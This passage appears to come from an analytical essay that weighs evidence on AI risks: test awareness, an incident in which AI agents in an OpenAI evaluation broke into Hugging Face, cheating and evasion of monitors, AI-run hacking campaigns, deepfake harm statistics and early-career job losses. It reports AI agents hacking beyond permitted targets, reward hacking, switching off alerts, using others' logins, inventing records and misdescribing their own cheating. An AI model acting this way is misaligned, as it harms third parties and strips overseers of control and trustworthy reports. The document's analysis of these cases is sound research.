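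A test's realism may not last, because small inconsistencies in the simulated responses of software tools can still reveal that a scenario is artificial. OpenAI expects that environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify. Evaluators would then have to rebuild their tests for each generation. As with benchmarks, each rebuilt test starts a new series of scores, so safety scores could hardly be both realistic and comparable over time.

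GPT-6.2 Astra illustrates the difficulty. OpenAI's November 2026 system card reported that it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of test awareness. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi argued that the similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading over time. He may be right, but given the Hsu and Arnesen result, the newer model may instead behave better in real use than its scores suggest.

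### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them, according to its August technical report on the incident.

METR investigated independently and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly aimed at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked. In July, The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* had instead described an attempt to get hold of a benchmark solution. In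 both accounts, the agents were trying to get a better test result, which looks much more like reward hacking than an attempt to gain power.

The incident was both an observed harm and a leading signal, but for different risks. The break-in harmed a third party. It was also a warning about loss of control, because relevant capabilities and a propensity to use them appeared together outside a laboratory, while people could still recover. A system that sorts evidence into signals and harms needs to allow for incidents that are both.

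The incident was not loss of control under either wording of the Report's definition. The agents arguably did operate outside anyone's control for a time, since OpenAI didn't know that they were behind the attack. But OpenAI then contained them, and nothing suggests that this was nearly impossible. The training pauses that followed were expensive, but they were a precaution and not part of regaining control. The edition does not define "extremely costly", but a case that ended within days probably falls well short of it.

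This suits a definition meant to single out catastrophes, but it makes the definition useless for counting, because a tally of loss-of-control events would stay at zero until recovery had failed. It would be better to count near misses, perhaps recording the time from an agent's first unauthorised act until a responsible person notices. In July, nine days passed between the start of the attack and OpenAI's finding. In September, a model in training reached the live internet without permission, and OpenAI's monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The two cases differ too much to show a trend, but this delay is easy to define and policymakers would understand it.

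The incident also made parts of the 2026 edition out of date. Bengio and colleagues had written in February that agents lacked the capacity for sustained autonomous operation. Five months later, more than 30 hours passed between the agents leaving their test environment and the breach. Hundreds of agents shared the work, so this doesn't prove that any single agent can follow a plan for 30 hours. But the list of seven capabilities, which mentions delegating tasks, has no entry for this kind of coordination among many agents.

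The case deserves less weight as evidence of propensity because the evaluation had set the agents to hacking, so they were already looking for ways into computer systems when they went beyond their permitted targets. An agent booking travel might never look for such access. Still, more than half of the agents joined in, which is hard to dismiss because an isolated fault would not normally spread that far.

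### Smaller incidents and the argument from monitoring

The UK AI Security Institute measured milder rule-breaking in the same month. It ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks with clear rules. All five cheated in some runs, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The three OpenAI models, at 11.4% to 14.1%, are too close to rank reliably, because with this many runs a difference of less than about four points could easily be chance. The institute treats the rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed cases.

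Stronger models did not cheat more often. The institute thinks the details of training matter at least as much as capability. That is mildly good news, because developers can change how they train models. The finding also complicates the early evidence Bengio and colleagues cited in the 2026 edition that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flaws in their feedback.

One of the models went further during a task that the institute had set up wrongly and that had no solution. It tried to reach the institute's own evaluation systems and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage and leaked nothing, but the institute acknowledged that it could have succeeded against weaker infrastructure (Help Net Security, *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, 2026).

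Other cases come from ordinary work inside OpenAI. One agent switched off security alerts because it read a user's instruction not to send messages too broadly. This counts as oversight evasion because of its effect, although a misunderstanding fully explains it. In July, OpenAI paused internal use of a new model built for long tasks after failures that its earlier tests had not caught. It turned those failures into new tests and found that doing better on them led to safer behaviour in real use. OpenAI also has AI agents search for misbehaviour by varying a model's tasks and surroundings, and they have found models using other people's login details and inventing records to replace lost ones. Because these agents look for the worst cases, their findings don't show how common such behaviour is.

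Sceptics argue that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The September case supports this argument, as does an experiment in which OpenAI replayed the record of the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their test environment, more than 30 hours before the breach. But OpenAI had expanded the system after the incident to prevent such cases, so its success here is limited evidence that it would catch others.

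Other evidence from the same months is less comforting. When models cheated in the UK institute's tests, their written reasoning often didn't mention it, and when asked, they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

The broadest finding, published on 2 December 2026, is that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some "faster than we anticipated". *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent monitorable to the extent that somebody can catch it doing something undesirable. In May, the institute had predicted that the foundations of oversight would erode unless someone intervened. It then tracked these properties while testing new models before release.

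The sceptics' argument therefore describes the present better than the likely future. Monitors catch agents that make little effort to hide, and most incidents so far seem to have involved such agents. But the argument holds only if monitors keep working as models improve, and the institute's trend is evidence against that. The trend doesn't show that monitoring will fail, because developers can respond, and the September alert suggests that they sometimes do so quickly.

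Outsiders may soon be able to check more of this. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo Research, which will have a team of six inside the company for four months. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the claims Apollo will assess: that training did not encourage models to subvert safeguards, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The claim about detectable reasoning will probably be the hardest to defend, given what the UK institute found in December.

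## Cyberattacks: from test results to documented use

AI-assisted hacking already has victims, while loss of control has so far led only to warning signs and near misses. By the end of 2025, an AI company had described several real hacking campaigns, so hacking is probably the best case in the series for checking how much warning the tests gave.

### What the editions report

In the 2025 edition, Bengio wrote that AI could do cybersecurity tasks of low and medium complexity. Much of the evidence came from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a person or a model breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden data. Without guidance, models solved none of the exercises that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. They were improving quickly at finding vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that attackers exploit. OpenAI's o1 found 79% of the vulnerabilities in software from the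 AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, while a model four months older found 21%. State-sponsored hackers were exploring how AI could help them, but no published system had broken into a real network by itself.

For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues returned to the same competition, where one AI system had found 77% of the flaws that the organisers planted in real software. The two editions' figures don't form a series, so they don't show that progress stopped just short of 80%. The first describes one model on a benchmark, and the second describes a complete system in the competition's final. The 2026 edition's summary also puts the 77% system in the top 5% of over 400 mostly human teams. That is hard to reconcile with a final in which the competitors used AI systems, and the summary may combine two separate results.

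Evidence of actual use changed more clearly. The 2026 edition reports "strong evidence" that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers actively use AI in their operations, although nobody had yet reported a fully autonomous attack.

### What a simulated range measures

Capture-the-flag exercises test one skill at a time, while a real attack combines many. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore also tests AI agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several computers. An agent gets access to the network and an objective, and has to find and carry out the whole attack alone. AISI counts the steps it completes.

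"The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a simulated company that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, a level at which no model had succeeded before April 2025.

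In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, up from three. That rise is weak evidence of progress on its own, because two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version probably was somewhat better, because it also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before. The newer version came without a new product release, so a test result applies only to the version tested and can be out of date within weeks.

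"The Last Ones" has no security staff, few defensive tools, and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the agent starts inside the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once given access. AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for the attacker. On 1 December 2026 it announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours, perhaps for the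 fastest run.)

Zero Energy is still easier than many real targets in some ways. It had automated protection but nobody to respond to an intrusion, one standard Windows defence was off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. Yet AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could help an attacker. That is a fair description of the models' abilities, but they could do worse against real organisations.

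Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made a similar distinction, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

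### The shrinking doubling time

The ranges are too few and too different to show a trend. To measure one, AISI uses a larger set of narrow tasks and calculates a time horizon much as METR does, at 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. In a year, the horizon would grow about 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second.

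Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either rate implied. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours from there would take almost five doublings, or 39 months at the November rate and 23 months at the February rate. By May 2026, about eight months after Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview was solving all of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt.

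There are only six such tasks, though, and few experts have attempted them under timed conditions. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* therefore leaves open whether the two models belong to a new, faster trend. The 4.7-month estimate is fairly robust, since leaving out any one model keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from METR's 80% horizons for software tasks since late 2024.

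AISI limits models in this series to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) per task, compared with up to 100 million on the ranges. Without the cap, the best models succeed so often that no horizon can be calculated. The cap makes results from different dates comparable, but the resulting figures are less and less informative about what a well-funded attacker could do.

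### Documented use

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, the company's programming tool. It also described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

A more serious case followed within weeks. In mid-September, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that turned out to be an espionage campaign, and published its findings on 13 November. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations and used Claude Code to automate 80–90% of the work, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). People stepped in only for critical decisions. Anthropic attributed the campaign "with high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

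In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic wrote that its tests had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months. The company had expected further progress, but even with both test results and misuse data, it was surprised by how quickly attackers' use of these capabilities had developed at scale.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 this way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. People still chose the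 targets in these operations and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

These cases show that attackers use AI and that the attacks do damage, but not how much of the damage would have happened without AI. The International AI Safety Report 2026 tried to isolate AI's contribution by comparing the trend in each type of attack with the evidence of AI's role. Theft of data and passwords had increased, and one source reported an 87% rise in ransomware attacks on industrial organisations. The report judged AI's contribution to be limited and probably secondary to other causes. Even the increase is uncertain, since better detection also raises the number of recorded attacks.

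### How much warning there was

The timeline below measures each event from mid-September 2025, when Anthropic detected the espionage campaign.

| Date | Test results | Documented use | Distance from detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | AI can carry out simple attacks but not sophisticated ones | – | 16 months before |
| January 2025 | Low- and medium-complexity tasks | State-sponsored groups explore AI | 7½ months before |
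| April 2025 | First success on an expert-level AISI exercise | – | 5 months before |
| August 2025 | – | Extortion and AI-generated ransomware | 1 month before |
| November 2025 | AISI estimates a doubling time of eight months | Anthropic discloses the espionage campaign | 2 months after |
| February 2026 | 2026 edition reports the 77% competition result | 2026 edition reports active criminal and state use | 4½ months after |
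| April 2026 | 32-step range completed in 3 of 10 attempts | – | 7 months after |
| May 2026 | Same range completed in 6 of 10 attempts | – | 8 months after |
| September 2026 | – | Anthropic reports that AI-run operations have spread | 12 months after |
| December 2026 | Hardened range solved | – | 14½ months after |

The warning time ranges from 16 months to less than zero, depending on what counts as the signal. Success on expert-level exercises seems the most reasonable choice, because a general statement about simple attacks could have preceded almost any later event. It gives a warning time of about five months. But this choice is easier in hindsight, because nobody could have known in April 2025 that this result, rather than the next one, would come shortly before such a campaign.

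The range results came after the campaign because the range tests a model working alone, where one mistake can end the attempt. The attackers of 2025 could step in when the AI got stuck. The report's 2025 edition had already noted that models often produce near misses that a person with moderate experience could correct, and that researchers had barely studied this kind of teamwork. AISI's December tests didn't measure it either. Tests of AI working alone will therefore tend to give late warning of attacks in which AI helps people.

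Range results may still give early warning of attacks that need no human. Anthropic's cases up to August 2026 include no such attack. If the July break-in at Hugging Face counts as one, it came about three months after the first completed range. AI agents carried out that break-in during a test that went wrong.

The five-month figure is an upper limit on the useful warning time, which runs from a signal to attackers' first use of the capability. Outsiders can observe only the time from the signal to the detection of that use, which is always at least as long because attackers start before anyone catches them. If another group ran a similar campaign in June 2025 and nobody noticed, the real warning time was about two months. The public also learned of the September campaign two months after its detection.

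Even the upper limit depends on Anthropic having described the campaign correctly. If Anthropic overstated how much of the work AI did, attackers reached this level of automation after September, and the warning time was longer. AI companies have reasons to stay silent, but also to exaggerate, because a report like this makes the product look powerful and the company look vigilant. There is little outside evidence. Microsoft published its own account of one part of the Russian-linked operation, and The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

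More disclosures of the same type would not solve this problem. The largest collection covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% used AI to write malware or other offensive tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). But the collection includes only accounts that Anthropic's filters and investigators caught, so the percentage describes detected attackers, and a rise in bans could reflect better filters alone. An attacker who runs a downloadable model on private computers wouldn't appear in any company's figures. Anthropic also warns that the cases in its September 2026 report aren't typical.

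None of the cyber cases in that report involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which have extra safeguards against hacking. Restricting a model may therefore delay misuse and give more warning time, at least until similar capabilities become available elsewhere.

Attackers were running largely automated campaigns no more than about five months after models first passed expert-level exercises. This is only one case, and the next interval could be different. But five months is long enough for a company to update its software and much too short for a legislature to write a law. For cyber risk, measures triggered by a signal will work only if somebody has prepared them in advance.

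### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

A tool that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first. In 2025, Bengio named two conditions under which AI would favour attackers. One is that AI automates the tasks needed for attack but not the corresponding defences. The other is that attackers have access to the best AI while some defenders don't. He thought hospitals and electricity substation operators were especially exposed, because they have limited budgets, old equipment or strict rules on new technology.

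The best evidence that attackers have the advantage is how fast they now work. In one ShinyHunters case, attackers stole a company's data within hours of first gaining access. The Russian-linked group had AI agents revise its tools whenever security products recognised them. Anthropic concludes that, "at least in theory", each new detection method is now a greater burden for defenders than for a capable attacker. Models have also improved quickly at exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

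Epoch AI also collected the best evidence of AI helping defenders. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could secure their own software. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that leading models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

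It is unclear how much of this increase reflects a better model. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for the search. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools the project had used before. This result is encouraging for defence, because it suggests that defenders can find most of the discoverable flaws in a program if they look hard enough.

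Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until users install the fix. In 2025, Bengio gave the example of Heartbleed, a serious flaw that left systems exposed for weeks after a fix was available. A wave of discoveries can help attackers for a while, because they can learn from each published fix what to look for in systems that haven't been updated. Haigh now wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days.

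The most likely outcome is probably that large software makers with access to the best models may become safer, while organisations that run old systems and update them slowly become easier targets. The evidence that AI helps defenders comes mostly from the first group, and the evidence that it helps attackers comes from whichever victims the attackers chose, so both sets of findings can be correct.

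### What would answer the question

Counts of discovered flaws and banned accounts each describe only one side, attack or defence. The outcome that matters is the number of successful break-ins, which is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year against a group of companies and 2% succeed, resulting in 20 break-ins. If AI then doubles the attempts while better defences cut the success rate to 1.5%, break-ins rise to 30. With twice as many attempts, break-ins fall below the original 20 only if the success rate drops below 1%.

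To measure this, researchers would have to follow a fixed sample of organisations, including small ones, for several years and record attempted and successful intrusions by the same rules throughout. They would also need a common standard for deciding whether the attackers had used AI. For each serious vulnerability, the useful dates are when the patch was released, when most users had installed it, and when the first known attack occurred. Defenders are gaining if patches start to reach users before attackers can exploit the flaw.

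Experiments could answer part of the question sooner. AISI plans ranges with active defences, and it could run the same attack against human defenders with and without AI. It could also give some human attackers an AI model and others only ordinary tools, as in the biology trial by Hong and colleagues. Such a trial would be much easier to run for hacking than for biology, because a simulated network is close to a real one and participants don't have to grow cells by hand.

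## Deepfake crime and early-career jobs: counting harms that have begun

Few AI harms have the long-running, consistent measurements that would settle the question about hacking. Researchers counting harms that have already begun mostly rely on incident reports or population statistics. Incident reports are the main evidence on deepfakes, AI-generated images, videos or recordings of real people doing or saying things they never did. The effects on jobs appear in population statistics such as payrolls and household surveys.

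The evidence on deepfakes and the evidence on jobs have opposite weaknesses. Deepfakes are by definition made with AI, but nobody knows how many people they have harmed. Payroll data measure employment very well but don't show why a company stopped hiring.

### How the OECD monitor counts incidents

The 2026 edition charts the OECD's monthly count of reported events involving AI-generated content. The count has risen significantly since 2021. It comes from the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which relies entirely on news coverage.

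According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same occurrence into an "event". The monitor takes the events that mention AI, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest. An event is an incident if AI directly or indirectly led to actual harm, and a hazard if AI plausibly could lead to harm. The models classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. Finally, another model compares the event with the ten most similar ones in the database and merges duplicates.

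Several of these steps can distort the count. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to enter the database as a separate event, so a case that returns to the news when it reaches court may count twice. The database also mixes incidents with hazards, so the chart may include warnings about harm that hasn't happened. The total is unclear too, because the OECD's description gives two different figures for the number of incidents and hazards a day, about 10 and about 30.

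The method also changed in November 2024, partway through the rise. OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the older system, which looked for sentences that connected two named things, such as a carmaker and its driving software, through an incident. That system used a looser definition that included "deviations from expected performance". In tests, 89% of the incidents it flagged were real and it found 90% of the real ones, but it identified the type of harm correctly only 57% of the time. The OECD is reclassifying the old events with the new method, which should eventually make the series consistent. The OECD has not given comparable accuracy figures for the new method.

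The AI Incident Database, a separate collection, partly addresses the mixing of harms and hazards. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes labels that distinguish harms that have occurred from harms that may occur later. At the time, 214 incidents had these labels.

The OECD chart is good evidence that deepfake abuse happens and that the news covers it much more than it did in 2021. It can also show roughly when journalists first noticed a new type of abuse. But it doesn't count victims, since one defrauded company and a whole class of girls at one school would each count as one event.

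### Twice the reports, the same harm

The number of incidents in such a database depends on two things:

reported incidents = actual cases × share of cases that reach the database.

Suppose that in a country of one million adults, deepfakes harm 10,000 people a year, each in a separate case. In the first year, journalists cover 1% of the cases. In the second year, journalists cover 2% because a famous victim has made the subject newsworthy.

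| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cases | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that reaches the database | 1% | 2% |
| Reported incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Victims expected in a random survey of 16,000 adults | 160 | 160 |

Reported incidents can double even though the harm hasn't changed. It is just as possible for the count to stay flat while the harm doubles, if editors lose interest and cover half as large a share of cases.

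A repeated survey avoids this problem because a similar sample answers the same question each time. Chance alone would move the 160 by about 25 in either direction, so the survey could easily detect a doubling but not a 10% rise. Interviewers could also ask victims whether they had told the police or a journalist, which would help estimate the missing share in the formula. Surveys have their own errors, and victims who won't talk to the police may not talk to an interviewer either.

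### Four percentages and what they measure

The International AI Safety Report 2026 also quotes several percentages. Only one measures how common deepfake abuse is, though three others are easy to mistake for such measures. The dates of the studies behind them appear only in the reference list.

The claim that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic comes from a 2019 report by Deeptrace, a deepfake-detection company. The report came out three years before ChatGPT, when making a convincing fake took much more skill. The edition's summary box still states the figure in the present tense and attributes it to "studies", though the main text mentions only one. The figure may still be roughly right, but a 2019 report can't show that.

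A 2024 study found that 15% of UK adults had seen deepfake pornographic images. In a third study, a survey of over 16,000 people in 10 countries, 2.2% (about 350 people) said someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. The fourth figure is the 80% success rate of cloned voices.

| Figure | Type | How it could rise without more victims |
|---|---|---|
| 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic | Composition of content | Other kinds of deepfake become rarer |
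| 15% of UK adults have seen deepfake pornography | Exposure | More people see the same images |
| 2.2% of respondents report being victims | Prevalence | More victims find out or are willing to say so |
| 80% of cloned voices pass as real | Capability | The cloning software improves |

The 96% figure is a share of videos, not people, so it doesn't measure prevalence, exposure or capability. Policymakers can use it to see which kind of abuse was most common in 2019. If people then made millions of harmless joke deepfakes, the percentage would fall even if the number of victims kept rising. Another percentage in the edition points the other way, with only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media classified as AI-generated. That figure also depends on people recognising AI content.

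The 80% figure is a leading indicator from a listening test. A real victim may be more suspicious than a test participant, or may be panicking because they hear a voice like their daughter's asking for money.

The 2.2% figure is the most useful of the four for judging the scale of harm. In a country with 50 million adults, it would mean 1.1 million victims. The OECD monitor adds about 30 incidents and hazards a day, or 11,000 a year, covering every kind of AI harm worldwide. The comparison is rough, because the survey figure covers abuse at any time in the past and one news event can involve many victims. Even so, news reports almost certainly miss nearly all cases.

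The 2.2% figure comes from a single survey. If researchers asked similar samples the same question every two years, policymakers could track one of the few AI harms that nearly everyone agrees is real.

### Why victims don't report

Both full editions mention that people are reluctant to report. The 2026 edition gives embarrassment and fear of further harm as reasons. These reasons apply to institutions as well as individuals. A company that sent money to a fake executive may not want its customers to know. Someone who pays a blackmailer over fake nude images does so to keep other people from seeing them, and reporting the threat to the police or a school means showing the images to strangers. Reporting can also be dangerous when the abuser is a partner.

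Victims may also see no point in reporting a deepfake, because its creator is hard to trace, especially if they used a model that anyone can download. Some victims don't know the images exist. Others are children, whom surveys of adults leave out. Schools have reported pupils using "nudify" apps on photos of classmates, mostly girls, but nobody knows how common this is. One of the studies the edition cites on the subject interviewed 17 educators.

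AI fraud is also hard to count because a victim who believed a cloned voice may never learn that it was a clone, and the case then looks like ordinary impersonation. As voice cloning improves, more AI fraud will probably be counted only as general fraud, so the count of AI fraud could fall because the fakes have got better. Presumably, some victims also make the opposite mistake and blame AI for a good human impostor.

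Detection software can't easily replace victims' reports for counting deepfake crimes. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which deepfake detectors performed about 50% worse on real-world deepfakes than on the usual test sets, so an automated search of the internet would miss many fakes.

Under-reporting would matter less if the share of unreported cases stayed constant, because the trend would still be correct. But governments and charities are trying to make reporting easier, and the OECD plans to add open submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor. These changes are good for victims, but they will raise the counts even if harm does not increase.

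### What the editions say about jobs

Incident reports are even less useful for measuring AI's effect on employment. A newspaper can report that a company has dismissed 500 people, but when a company doesn't advertise a job, the person who would have got it never knows. Detecting this harm requires statistics on the whole workforce.

In the 2025 edition, Bengio treated job losses mainly as a future possibility. AI could automate a very wide range of tasks, and many people could lose their current jobs, but many economists expected new jobs and higher demand elsewhere to offset some or all of the losses. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported early evidence that showed no effect on total employment but some signs of lower demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

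This summary is careful, but the introduction to the chapter on risks is less so. It lists effects on labour markets among its examples of "real-world harm" that AI is already causing, although economists disagree about whether AI is the cause.

### The 19% gap

The most influential evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees.

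The researchers ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could plausibly help with or take over, using ratings that GPT-4 had produced, and divided them into five groups. They then compared workers aged 22–25 in the two most exposed groups with workers of the same age in the other three. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. The gap is therefore

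1 − 0.89/1.10 = 0.19, or 19%.

Employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if they had grown as fast as the others. This doesn't mean that 19% of these jobs disappeared. Total employment in this age group fell by only about 2%, because growth in the less exposed occupations offset most of the decline.

Employment of people aged 35–49 in the same two exposed groups grew by about 10%, in line with less exposed occupations. If these occupations were simply in decline, older workers should have been affected too. Across all ages, employment at these firms rose by 6%, which is consistent with the 2026 edition's finding on total employment.

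The gap comes from reduced hiring. Young people in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. The decline is also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks themselves. One would expect that pattern if AI were replacing beginners, and it is probably the study's best evidence that AI is a cause.

The new 19% figure isn't directly comparable with the declines of 13% and 16% reported in the study's first two versions. Those came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm, while the new figure is the simple comparison above. By the simple method, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has still widened by four points in eleven months.

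### How far the gap can be trusted

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results "early, descriptive indicators", not estimates of what AI caused. They also report three findings that weaken the case for AI as the cause.

The occupations most exposed to AI were already following an unusual trend before ChatGPT. They grew much faster than the least exposed ones during the pandemic, and the difference then shrank. Relative to the least exposed group, the most exposed group has fallen by about 30 percentage points since its peak in mid-2020, and 13 of those points only reversed the pandemic boom. The remaining 17 are harder to explain this way, because a return to normal should have stopped in late 2022.

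Adjusting for education makes a larger difference. With no adjustments, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces this relative fall to 9 points. It is hard to say which estimate is better. If something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the adjustment rightly removes its effect. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment also removes part of AI's effect.

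The gap is also much smaller in official data. The American Community Survey, a large annual government survey, shows a difference of 2.2 points between the most and least exposed fifths from 2022 to 2024, with a range that includes zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. In professional, information and financial services, the two figures are close (21.3 and 23.1 points). Most of the difference between the sources is in education, health and public administration. The finding therefore seems fairly solid for office work, but it doesn't support applying the 19% to the whole American economy.

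### Remote work as the rival explanation

Remote work spread shortly before AI chatbots did, and in largely the same occupations. Software developers rank near the top for both, and electricians near the bottom. Remote work could plausibly hurt beginners because it makes them harder to supervise and slows their learning, so experienced workers become the safer hire.

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) tests the two explanations, AI and remote work, against each other using records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Taken separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work predict about the same fall in the junior share of new hires, roughly 5 percentage points by 2025 for a large difference in exposure (two standard deviations). When the model includes both, the effect of remote work remains,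 but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

They also found that firms that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021–2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors than similar firms that hadn't. This evidence of what firms did is stronger than a ranking of occupations, although firms that chose remote work may have differed in other ways.

The timing also favours remote work over AI as the explanation. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. AI can't have caused that early part of the decline. The Stanford researchers have become less definite about when AI's effects began. 6abc's *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* reports that they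 now allow for any time from 2022 to 2024.

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's measure, the 18-point decline shrank only to 15 points. They found the same pattern in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were young. They suspect the disagreement comes from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payrolls. Definitions of "junior" also differ between the two studies, one based on age and the other on the seniority of the position.

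Neither study is clearly more convincing. Remote work better explains the start of the decline, and it probably explains some of the rest. But Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, and the gap in the payroll data has widened since. It is less obvious why remote work would keep widening the gap in 2026, or why the declines would be concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks. Lambert and Schindler don't rule out a strong effect of AI.

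The two causes may also be connected. Deming argues that remote work prepared office jobs for AI by breaking them into separate tasks that a machine could read. If he is right, adjusting for remote work hides part of AI's effect, because some jobs became easy to automate only after they went remote.

### Why official statistics don't settle the question

Graduate unemployment is the figure cited most often in public arguments. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures for the second quarter of 2026, when 5.6% of recent American graduates were unemployed and 42% were underemployed, which usually means that their jobs didn't require a degree.

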